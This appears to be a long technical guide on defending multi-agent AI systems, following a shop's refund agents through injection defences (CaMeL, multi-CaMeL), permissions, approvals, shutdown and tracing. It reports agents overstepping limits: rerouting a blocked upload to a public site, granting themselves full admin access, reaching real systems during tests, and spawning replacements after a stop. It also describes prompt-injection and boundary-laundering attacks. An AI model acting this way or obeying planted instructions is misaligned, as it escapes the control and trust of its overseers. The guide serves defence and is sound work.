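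Filters are meant to remove injections before the model reads them. OpenAI considers detecting an injection as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A strict filter also removes useful text. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set aimed at DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but it lowered the model's success rate on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. New attacks adapted to the filter succeeded 8.2% of the time.

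AutoDojo also found that vague requests are riskier. On banking tasks with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action most open, and 13.9% when the user fully specified the request. "Refund the broken items in order 4417" is therefore safer than "deal with this customer's email".

### Keeping outside text away from the power to act

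Training and filters make an injection less likely to work, but they can't rule it out. A designer can get a firmer guarantee by limiting what one agent can read and do. According to OpenAI, an attack needs a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). To steal customer records, an attacker needs an agent that reads outside text, has access to private data and can send that data out. To cause a wrong refund, the attacker needs only an agent that reads outside text and can use the payment tool.

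Even without a payment tool, an agent that reads emails can pass on instructions from them if it can send free text to the agent that pays. The shop can restrict the message as well. For example, the email reader could have no tools and be allowed to return only a selection of items from the order. For order 4417, it could return the bulbs, the lamp, both or neither. The harness would reject anything else, so no sentence from the email could reach the payment subagent.

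An injection can still make the reader select both items, but the worst result is a refund of €84 to the card used for the order. The customer could get the same refund by falsely claiming that the lamp broke. Human support staff face such claims too, and OpenAI notes that companies use software to limit the refunds each customer can receive.

A sandbox alone provides less protection than this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if the sandbox allows the agent to send email, private data can still leave in a plausible message. ChatGPT has a more specific safeguard. When it detects that a web request would pass information from the conversation to a third party, it blocks the request or shows the user the information.

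### Fixing the plan before reading the email

A list of four answers works for refunds because the task is predictable. For more varied work, the programmer Simon Willison proposed using two models in 2023. A privileged model plans the actions but never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this idea in 2025 with CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning".

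In CaMeL, the privileged model receives the trusted request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the refund, the plan might be:

```python
order = get_order("4417")
email = get_email("4417")
broken = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which of these items arrived broken?", email, order["items"])
amount = sum(item["price"] for item in broken)
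issue_refund("4417", amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the email and the quarantined model's answer as variables, and the privileged model doesn't see either. The email can change the contents of `broken`, and if the plan has branches, it can affect which one runs. But it can't add a second payment or a message to a stranger, because the plan contains no such step. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity.

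CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so the shop has to decide who the user is. If the shop makes the customer the user, the privileged model will treat the customer's email as an instruction, and CaMeL won't protect against anything harmful in it. The trusted request should come from the shop's own software, for example "Handle the damage complaint for order 4417", with the order number taken from the customer's account.

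### Tracking where the refund amount came from

A fixed plan can still pay the wrong amount if the email influences it. CaMeL therefore also records the sources of every value and who may read it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use a simple version in which a value calculated from several others takes the least trusted label among them. For the refund, the labels would be:

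| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Order number, 4417 | The shop's request | Trusted |
| Prices, €60 and €24 | The order database | Trusted |
| Broken items | The quarantined model's reading of the email | Untrusted |
| Amount, €24 | The prices and the list of broken items | Untrusted |

Just before a tool runs, the interpreter applies a rule to its arguments. One of CaMeL's rules allows a password change only if the new password has a trusted source. The equivalent for refunds would be:

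```python
if is_trusted(order_id) and is_trusted(amount):
    return Allowed()
return Denied("The order or the amount depends on outside text.")
```

This blocks an €84 refund caused by an instruction in the email, but it also blocks the correct €24 refund, because the email is the only evidence of what broke. Worse, it allows the €84 refund if a program reaches that figure by adding up every item in the order, since the figure then comes entirely from the trusted database. The label shows who could have influenced a value but not whether the value is right, so the shop still needs the price checks that catch honest mistakes.

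The shop could have an employee confirm the list of broken items, which would give the amount a trusted source. Alternatively, it could always require a trusted source only for the order number, which determines the card that receives the money. The amount could then depend on the email, as long as code calculated it from the database prices. An email could affect how much the customer gets back for the order, but it couldn't redirect the money to a different order.

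Labels can also miss indirect influence. Consider a plan that contains these lines:

```python
amount = 84
if only_bulbs_broken:      # the answer comes from the email
    amount = 24
```

If the email leads the quarantined model to answer "no", the second assignment never runs. The amount stays at 84, and the interpreter may still label it trusted, although the email's content determined it. Garby, Gordon and Sands identified this kind of gap in CaMeL's interpreter.

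Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the plan before any tool runs. Their software lists the paths a program could take and tests them all against rules, such as a rule that every refund must follow a policy lookup. If it finds a violation, the privileged model receives a description of the path that caused it and can revise the plan. In a test based on security incidents, the check caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, though the researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

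### When every agent is protected but the team isn't

CaMeL protects a single agent. In a team, the orchestrator's plan may insert the quarantined model's answer into an assignment for another agent. The receiving agent treats the assignment as a trusted request, so its privileged model reads the outside text directly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this boundary laundering and demonstrates it with three agents, each running CaMeL. An instruction planted in a database of job applicants did not change the first two agents' plans, but it led the third agent to add a step that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

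They also prove that the problem is general. If a tool can return untrusted text, and agents can use its results in their instructions to other agents, protecting each agent separately can't guarantee that the team's plan stays fixed.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every assignment two channels. The difference for the refund would look like this:

```python
# Outside text becomes part of the instruction
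payment_agent(f"Refund order 4417. Details: {summary}")

# Outside text stays in a separate channel
payment_agent(
    message="Refund the items in broken_items for order 4417.",
    variables={"broken_items": broken},
)
```

The receiving agent's privileged model reads only `message`, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The values in `variables` keep their labels when they pass to the next agent.

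The two channels also let the shop follow the advice to include the customer's own words in every handoff, even though those words can contain an injection. The shop can put them in `variables`, where the payment agent's quarantined model can compare them with the list of broken items.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the design on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of planted instructions. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 trials for each model and design.

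| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the individually protected agents used boundary laundering. The low attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is probably due more to limited ability than to resistance, since the model completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks. The zero rate for an unprotected GPT-5.5 doesn't prove that it is immune, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model.

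The researchers measured how CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL affect task success on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four subagents answer questions about industrial equipment. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Most of the additional failures occurred because the task needed an action that became apparent only after a tool had returned its result, when the plan was already fixed. In others, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the orchestrator's program continued anyway.

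These tests fixed the plan but applied no rules to the arguments. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with such rules, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks. The system completed 49 of them. In 22 cases the plan was wrong, which a stronger model might have avoided. But CaMeL also blocked at least 17 tasks, much as the strict refund rule would block the correct €24 refund.

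*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this drawback by letting the agent plan as it goes. Just before each call runs, the software compares the call's effects with what the authenticated request permits. On eight benchmarks, it had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and lost at most three percentage points of ordinary task success. However, the tested version can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked, so the paper's strongest guarantee doesn't apply to it.

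The results are less encouraging for agents that work through a command line. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent, a system that restricts an agent's privileges, on five models. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut task success by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The only added defence that clearly helped was a change to the model itself. The study tested versions adapted for shell commands, not CaMeL as designed. A shell command can do almost anything, so it is probably much harder to write a useful rule for one than for a refund with two arguments.

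### Whether the problem is solved

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved and compared it to scams, as The Decoder reported. In a March 2026 article, OpenAI was somewhat more hopeful and said it expects future models to resist manipulation better than people do, but it still advised developers to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Anthropic and Google likewise emphasise several layers of defence and continual testing, according to Techzine.

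Anthropic's strongest statement about Opus 5 came in July 2026, when Boris Cherny called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He did not claim that successful injection was impossible, and the test results do not show that it is. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, no successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%. A month earlier, Ariel Fogel of the security organisation OWASP had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

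A shop choosing its defences now can follow OpenAI's suggestion and ask what controls it would place on a human employee in the agent's position. A new employee on the refund desk would probably have a spending limit and need a manager to approve unusual cases.

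## Setting permissions and approvals

Suppose the lamp shop gives its agents a spending limit like a new employee's, so that a person must approve every refund above €50 before it is issued. Whether that limit is enough depends on what else the agents can do, so the shop should find that out first.

### Listing and sorting the side effects

The list of side effects should come from the tools' code and passwords, because a tool's description may leave some out. A tool that runs any Python code can do everything allowed by the passwords it can access. The Replit agent was working on a development database but could also change the live one, which a list based on its task would have missed.

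The shop can then sort the actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo that harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. An approval mainly makes a failure less likely, while a spending limit reduces the damage.

| Action | Plausible harm | Can the shop undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
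| Look up an order | Little, if the data stays inside the system | Nothing to undo | Runs freely |
| Add a note to an order | Misleads a later agent | Yes | Runs freely |
| Start a subagent | Wasted tokens | It can stop the subagent but not recover the cost | Runs freely within a fixed number |
| Write to the customer | A false promise | No, it can only send a correction | Automatic check |
| Refund or credit up to €50 | A small overpayment | Only if the customer cooperates or hasn't spent the credit | Automatic check |
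| Refund or credit above €50 | A larger overpayment | As above | Waits for a person |
| Change the refund policy | Every later refund is wrong | Yes, but not the payments made in the meantime | No agent can do it |

Store credit has to share the refund limit. Otherwise, if the shop holds an €84 refund, the agent could issue €84 in credit instead. A blocked agent may look for another way to finish its task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic check stopped it.

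### Giving each agent only the access it needs

Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the access its work requires. The order subagent can read orders, the policy subagent can read the policy, and only the payment subagent can issue refunds. The orchestrator needs none of these tools.

Leaving a tool out of an agent's list doesn't stop the agent from reaching the same function some other way. If all four agents run under one account with full database access, an order subagent that can run code may still be able to change a payment record. Each agent should therefore have its own account. For payments, the harness can also issue a temporary credential that works only for order 4417 and expires after ten minutes. The payment subagent then can't refund a different order, whatever its assignment contains.

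Agents shouldn't choose their own permissions either. In another of Anthropic's examples, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A test of whether the user could read the bills would have passed with that role.

Least privilege is hard to maintain because more access often makes an agent more useful. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access had become routine and made its developers more productive. The shop could easily end up granting similarly broad access through a series of reasonable exceptions, so it should give each exception an expiry date.

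### Limits that apply to the whole team

Limits on money, time, tokens and subagents restrict the damage when other safeguards fail. They have to cover the team's combined activity. If the €50 limit applies to each payment separately, €84 can go out without approval as two payments of €42. An agent might split a payment this way because an earlier call failed, without intending to avoid approval. The harness should add up all refunds and credits for the order, including any still in progress, before it compares the total with €50.

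Checks that look at one agent at a time have the same weakness, because each part of a harmful task can look harmless on its own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because the attackers had divided harmful work among several agents.

Subagents can multiply quickly. If every agent may start three others, four generations add 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 agents to the original one. If each has its own allowance of 50,000 tokens, together they can use about 6 million. The shop can prevent this by setting a single token allowance for each complaint, deducting every subagent's share from it, and not letting subagents start others.

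A daily limit on the total refunded reduces the damage from failures that affect many orders. At 10,000 refunds a month averaging €24, the shop pays out about €8,000 a day. A limit of €10,000 leaves some room for busy days and would stop further refunds that day if a fault started refunding every order in full. The limit belongs in the payment software or with the payment company, where an agent can't change it.

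A time limit can interrupt a run between a payment and its confirmation. When time runs out, the harness should block new payments but still check the result of any it has already sent.

### What the €50 rule catches

With the rule in place, the payment subagent still requests €84 for order 4417, but the harness holds the call before any money moves. An employee sees that the refund covers a lamp at €60 and bulbs at €24, while the customer's message, shown next to the request, mentions only broken bulbs. The employee rejects the request, and the agent submits a new one for €24.

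Whether an employee catches a wrong refund depends on what they see. They would probably quickly approve a screen that reads "Refund €84, order 4417, policy check passed". The harness should take the message and prices directly from the shop's records, because an orchestrator's summary could repeat the mistake that caused the wrong amount. The approval should apply only to the exact payment on the screen. If nobody responds, the refund should stay on hold.

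In another order, a lampshade costs €32 and a plug costs €8, and only the plug arrives broken. The system makes the same mistake and refunds €40. That is five times the correct amount, but it is below €50, so no employee sees it. The automatic price check would catch the error if the list of damaged items came from a reliable source.

The rule can also miss most of the money that the shop loses. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 monthly refunds are above €50, and 1% of all refunds are wrong. If the average overpayment is €60 on large refunds and €15 on small ones, the monthly losses are:

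- Above €50: 600 × 0.01 × €60 = €360
- Up to €50: 9,400 × 0.01 × €15 = €1,410

At two minutes per refund, employees would spend 20 hours a month to prevent at most €360 in losses. That is €18 per hour of work, which may not cover their wages. The rule is still useful against rare, very large mistakes, but the shop might do better with a higher threshold and a stricter automatic check on everything below it.

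Someone should also review a random sample of the small refunds after they are paid. If 1% of these refunds are wrong, a sample of 300 will very probably include at least one of them. The review can't prevent those payments, but it can reveal a fault that would otherwise continue for months.

### Why people can't approve everything

Asking a person to approve every action seems safer than choosing a threshold, but it quickly becomes impossible. Suppose 1,000 agents take 200 actions an hour each, and a person needs 30 seconds to review one:

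$$1{,}000 \times 200 \times 30 \text{ seconds} = 6{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 1{,}670 \text{ hours}.$$

Every hour of operation would create about 1,670 hours of review. Even a single agent would create 100 minutes of review per hour, which is more than one full-time reviewer could handle.

If only one action in 1,000 had to wait for a person, the whole team of agents would create 200 reviews an hour, which two people could handle. But the automatic check that selects those actions has to be precise. If it also held 0.5% of harmless actions by mistake, it would add about 1,000 reviews an hour, and each hour's extra reviews would take more than eight hours of work.

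### How often people approve

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to take individual actions. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. The rule covers every command for 5% of users, and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A policy of human approval can therefore provide much less oversight than it appears to.

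Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews each tool call and either allows or blocks it. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, can't be reversed or reach outside the user's environment. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

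To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. In each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

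Testers refused only six of the commands that got past the classifier. Using both checks would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have interrupted everyone at every request.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer working on a real project, because the code wasn't theirs and nothing they cared about could break. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Real users may well catch more than 13.6%, but they would have to catch several times that share to match the classifier.

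Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety software had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These aren't rates for ordinary sessions, and users who choose different modes may be doing different kinds of work.

### When to ask a person

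The strongest argument for human approval is that people can know things missing from the agent's context. An employee may remember that a customer's last three complaints were false, or that a supplier has just recalled a batch of lamps. A person can also question whether the task itself makes sense, which an automatic check on individual actions usually can't. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do object when the question is worth their attention.

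Automatic checks are useful because they examine the thousandth action as carefully as the first. They also make users less tempted to turn off permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes turning them off as one of two ways users avoid constant approvals. The other is a sandbox, which is safer but takes work to reconfigure whenever the agent needs a new capability.

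Automatic checks still make mistakes. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the classifier. Anthropic used some of them to improve it, which lowered its miss rate from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. A team that updates its own check should likewise rerun the old cases.

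These results favour automatic checks for routine actions and human review for a small number of plans, exceptions and serious decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the lamp shop, that could mean asking an employee to review a large refund or a change to the refund policy, but not every database lookup.

The harness also needs a rule for repeated refusals. Auto mode returns the user to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The shop could treat a refund to a new bank account the same way.

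### Stopping the whole team

Stopping the orchestrator may leave its subagents running. Each has its own loop, and some may be on other machines or waiting for a scheduled start. For example, a payment subagent can issue a refund after the orchestrator that requested it has stopped.

Sending every agent a message to stop isn't reliable, because the message is only text in each agent's context. The group may keep working even if each agent would obey the message on its own. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that a group can lack safety properties that its members have, including corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). For example, one agent might stop when told to, and another might notice the unfinished work and start a replacement.

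A dependable stop works through the software and in this order:

1. Block new actions by withdrawing the agents' credentials and closing their access to tools.
2. Prevent any agent from starting another, and cancel queued and scheduled work.
3. End every running loop, using a list that the harness keeps of all agents and which agent started each one.
4. Look up the outcome of actions already under way, such as payments without a confirmation.
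5. Save the traces before shutting down the machines that hold them.

Blocking actions first matters because 1,000 agents, each taking 200 actions an hour, together take about 3,300 actions a minute. The shop should rehearse the procedure with test payments and include a subagent that is in the middle of a task. The person on duty also needs the authority to start the procedure without waiting for a manager.

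*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published jointly by the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten practices. One is to shut down undesired activity, and the next is to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume. Restarting the refund system with the same credentials could repeat the incident.

### A thousand agents and one proof

In an experiment Anthropic published in November 2026, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. The experiment combined most of these safeguards at a scale where human approval would have been unworkable.

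The team had one lead and 999 helpers. Its task was to prove 60 statements, the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. Martin and his co-authors told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time. No researcher steered the work, and the agents decided how to organise it.

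The agents started with a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the proof, the definitions they needed and 47 smaller results from an earlier Anthropic project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents and one researcher took 11 days in that project to write 13 million lines of proof, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The new team finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the output tokens (roughly 2 billion) and a proof one-seventh as long (roughly 1.9 million lines). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the larger team, because the model was newer and the agents could use parts of the earlier work.

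Martin and his co-authors gave each agent its own sandbox on a separate virtual machine, with no internet access. They used separate machines partly because, when they ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power and they had to stop or restart those runs.

The only connection out of each sandbox led to a gateway, software that passed on requests to the language model, the shared code repository and a shared database. The agents used the database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Closing a gateway like this is also a good way to stop a team, because no agent can then reach the model for its next step, although a command already running inside a sandbox could continue.

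A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions afterwards. An automatic grader also checked each proof an agent submitted to the main version. If the agents had averaged 200 actions an hour, they would have taken about 5.7 million in total. One person spending 30 seconds on each action would have needed about 47,800 hours to review them all, or 24 years of full-time work.

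### How far the proof resembles other work

Martin and his co-authors call the run a toy experiment. Its most unusual advantage was that the agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. An agent could leave a false note in the shared database and waste other agents' time, but the note couldn't make an invalid proof pass.

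This kind of checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but a person still has to make sure the statement means what it is supposed to mean. Here the researchers supplied the statements and definitions. Similarly, a refund system that checks requests against a list of damaged items depends on someone making sure the list is accurate.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the agents behaved well. An agent could have tried to leave its sandbox or delete a colleague's work on the way to a correct result, so the classifier and the monitor were still useful even with the grader.

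Writing software with thorough tests is probably the closest ordinary equivalent to the proof run, though tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail. Customer service is much less similar, because refund agents have to read messages from strangers and make payments that are hard to recover, while the proof team could work without the internet and discard a failed attempt. The run is good evidence that a large team can finish a difficult task inside a closed environment, but a company that wants 1,000 agents to deal with its customers needs other evidence.

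### Who answers for a wrong refund

The lamp shop might use one company's model, a second company's harness and a third company's payment tool. The customer has a contract only with the shop, so the shop will usually have to put the mistake right. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

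The shop may be able to recover its loss from a supplier, depending on their contracts and on what failed. If the harness ignored the €50 limit, its developer needs to fix the fault and may have to compensate the shop. If the payment tool paid twice for a single idempotency key, the tool's supplier is the obvious party to claim from. But if everything worked as documented and the shop had set no limit, the shop's own decision let the €84 through. A model provider is unlikely to promise that its model will never choose a wrong amount.

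Several companies can also contribute to one failure. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Another company's misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Fixing the environment would have prevented the access but not corrected the models' behaviour.

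The shop's contracts should therefore state which company keeps which logs and for how long, who can shut down each part, and how quickly a supplier must report a fault or a change of model. Within the shop, a named person should be responsible for the payment limits. Otherwise the engineers and the finance department may each assume that the other chose them.

### Rules in the European Union and Singapore

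The EU's AI Act requires human oversight and logging for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A shop's ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but the shop could come under these rules if it used agents to select new employees.

The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. It would be hard to argue that an employee who approves 97% of requests without reading them provides effective oversight.

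High-risk systems must also record events automatically. Companies that use them generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. When a company builds a high-risk system from other firms' tools and components, the Act generally requires those firms to agree in writing to provide the information and technical help the company needs to comply.

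An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. A company buying an agent system now may still be using it when the duties begin, so it makes sense to ask about logs and stop controls before signing.

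On January 22, 2026, Singapore published guidance specifically for AI agents. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) summarises its four parts as assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and helping users act responsibly. The government issued an updated version on May 20, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

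Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers organisations that use another company's agents as well as those that build their own. A shop in Singapore therefore couldn't avoid responsibility for the €84 by saying it had bought the system.

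### Standards work in the United States

US work on agents has so far produced mostly voluntary guidance and drafts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that NIST also asked for comments on agent security and on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the work on identity in October. Identity matters for least privilege because a payment company can't apply different limits to two agents if both log in as the same user.

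On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agent systems and ways to reduce them, with comments open until December 18. NIST intends the catalogue to give later standards a common vocabulary.

The joint practices on incidents, from October, are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents. NIST, NSA and CISA call these systems "super intelligence" and explicitly include those made up of several subagents. They define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody directed and that go against their operator's rules or security measures. If an attacker used a planted instruction to trigger an €84 refund, that would fall outside the definition, so the shop's own incident procedure should cover both control incidents and attacks of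 this kind.

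## Monitoring a run and tracing a failure

The shop's incident procedure depends on its records. If an auditor asks a month later why the shop paid €84 for order 4417, the employee who answers probably didn't watch the run and has to reconstruct it from the trace.

### What a trace has to contain

A trace should let an outsider establish what the model received, what it requested, what the harness allowed and what happened next. A simplified record of the payment might look like this:

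```json
{
  "trace_id": "case-902",
  "span_id": "s14",
  "parent_span_id": "s11",
  "task_from": "customer account 20381, complaint form",
  "agent": "payment",
  "started_by": "orchestrator",
  "model": "exact version and settings",
  "context": "the complete request, as the harness sent it",
  "call": {"name": "issue_refund", "order_id": "4417", "amount": 84},
  "permission": {"decision": "allowed", "rule": "up to EUR 100"},
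  "result": "Paid EUR 84.00 to the card used for order 4417."
}
```

The model entry needs an exact version because a general model name may refer to a newer version by the time someone investigates. The permission entry includes the rule the harness applied so that an inspector can tell whether the shop set the limit too high or the harness ignored a lower one, which affects who should pay for the mistake. The `task_from` entry shows that a customer started the case, and the customer had no authority to set the amount through the complaint.

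Failures are harder to trace without the context, which developers may be tempted to leave out because it takes up the most space. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TraceElephant, a benchmark of complete traces from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. A language model searching the complete traces identified the step responsible for the failure in 30% of runs, compared with 17% when it had only each step's output, without the inputs or a description of the system.

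The harness can store each piece of text once and keep a list of the pieces in each request. In the earlier example of twenty requests that carry 115,000 tokens, this takes about a tenth of the space, because the last request contains only 10,500 tokens and nearly everything in the others is a repeat. Complete traces contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, so the shop has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

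### Linked spans

A span is a timed record of one operation. It has a start, an end, its own identifier and the identifier of the span that started it, called its parent. All the spans in a run share a trace identifier, so software can arrange them as a tree. At three seconds per model request, the refund would look like this, leaving out the steps inside the order and policy subagents:

```text
invoke_agent orchestrator             0–30 s
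  chat                                0–3 s
  invoke_agent orders                 3–9 s
  chat                                9–12 s
  invoke_agent policy                12–18 s
  chat                               18–21 s
  invoke_agent payment               21–27 s
    chat                             21–24 s
    execute_tool issue_refund        24 s
    chat                             24–27 s
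  chat                               27–30 s
```

The names follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate span types for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. Each `chat` is one request to a model. In documentation from the monitoring company Honeycomb, the model's name follows `chat`.

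The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026) reports that they had "Development" status in May 2026 and lists changes for AI systems in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search for only the new name would miss older records. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and version 1.41 added the workflow span. TrueFoundry advises developers to adopt the conventions but keep track of the version.

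The conventions for MCP also cover passing trace identifiers between a client and a tool server. This makes up for some of the grouping that inspectors lost when MCP dropped sessions, but only if the company running the server keeps its spans and agrees to share them.

None of the agent span types is specifically for a permission decision, so the harness has to add that information. The tree shows which step started which, but not which step caused an error. For example, the policy subagent's answer helped produce the payment, but the policy span isn't the parent of the payment span.

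### Working back from the €84 payment

Suppose the trace confirms that a faulty summary caused the wrong refund. An inspector can work backward from the payment, checking whether each earlier step was a mistake given what the agent or tool had received.

| Step, latest first | What it had to go on | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool pays €84 | A valid call for €84 | No |
| The payment subagent requests €84 | An assignment to refund the whole order | No |
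| The orchestrator assigns a full refund | The policy answer and the customer's message | Yes, the message mentions only broken bulbs |
| The policy subagent answers that broken goods qualify in full | A question about an order that arrived broken | No |
| The orchestrator asks about an order that arrived broken | The customer's message and the order details | Yes, it leaves out that the lamp is fine |
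| The order subagent lists a lamp and bulbs | The order database | No |

The orchestrator made both mistakes, and correcting either would probably have led to a refund of €24. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, provide a rule for choosing between them. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. That mistake is decisive if

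$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. For order 4417, that is the orchestrator's question to the policy subagent.

TraceElephant instead labels a later agent's step as the failure if that agent had the job of catching the error and missed it. If the shop had given the payment subagent the customer's message and told it to compare every refund with that message, the label would go to the payment subagent's step, even though the faulty question would be the same. An incident report should therefore state which rule it follows. Under either rule, the shop should fix both the summary and the missing check.

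### Why the visible error is often not the cause

An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. An early bad decision may not have visible effects until many steps later. In the refund, the orchestrator asked its faulty question about ten seconds into the run, and the money moved at 24 seconds, with no error in between.

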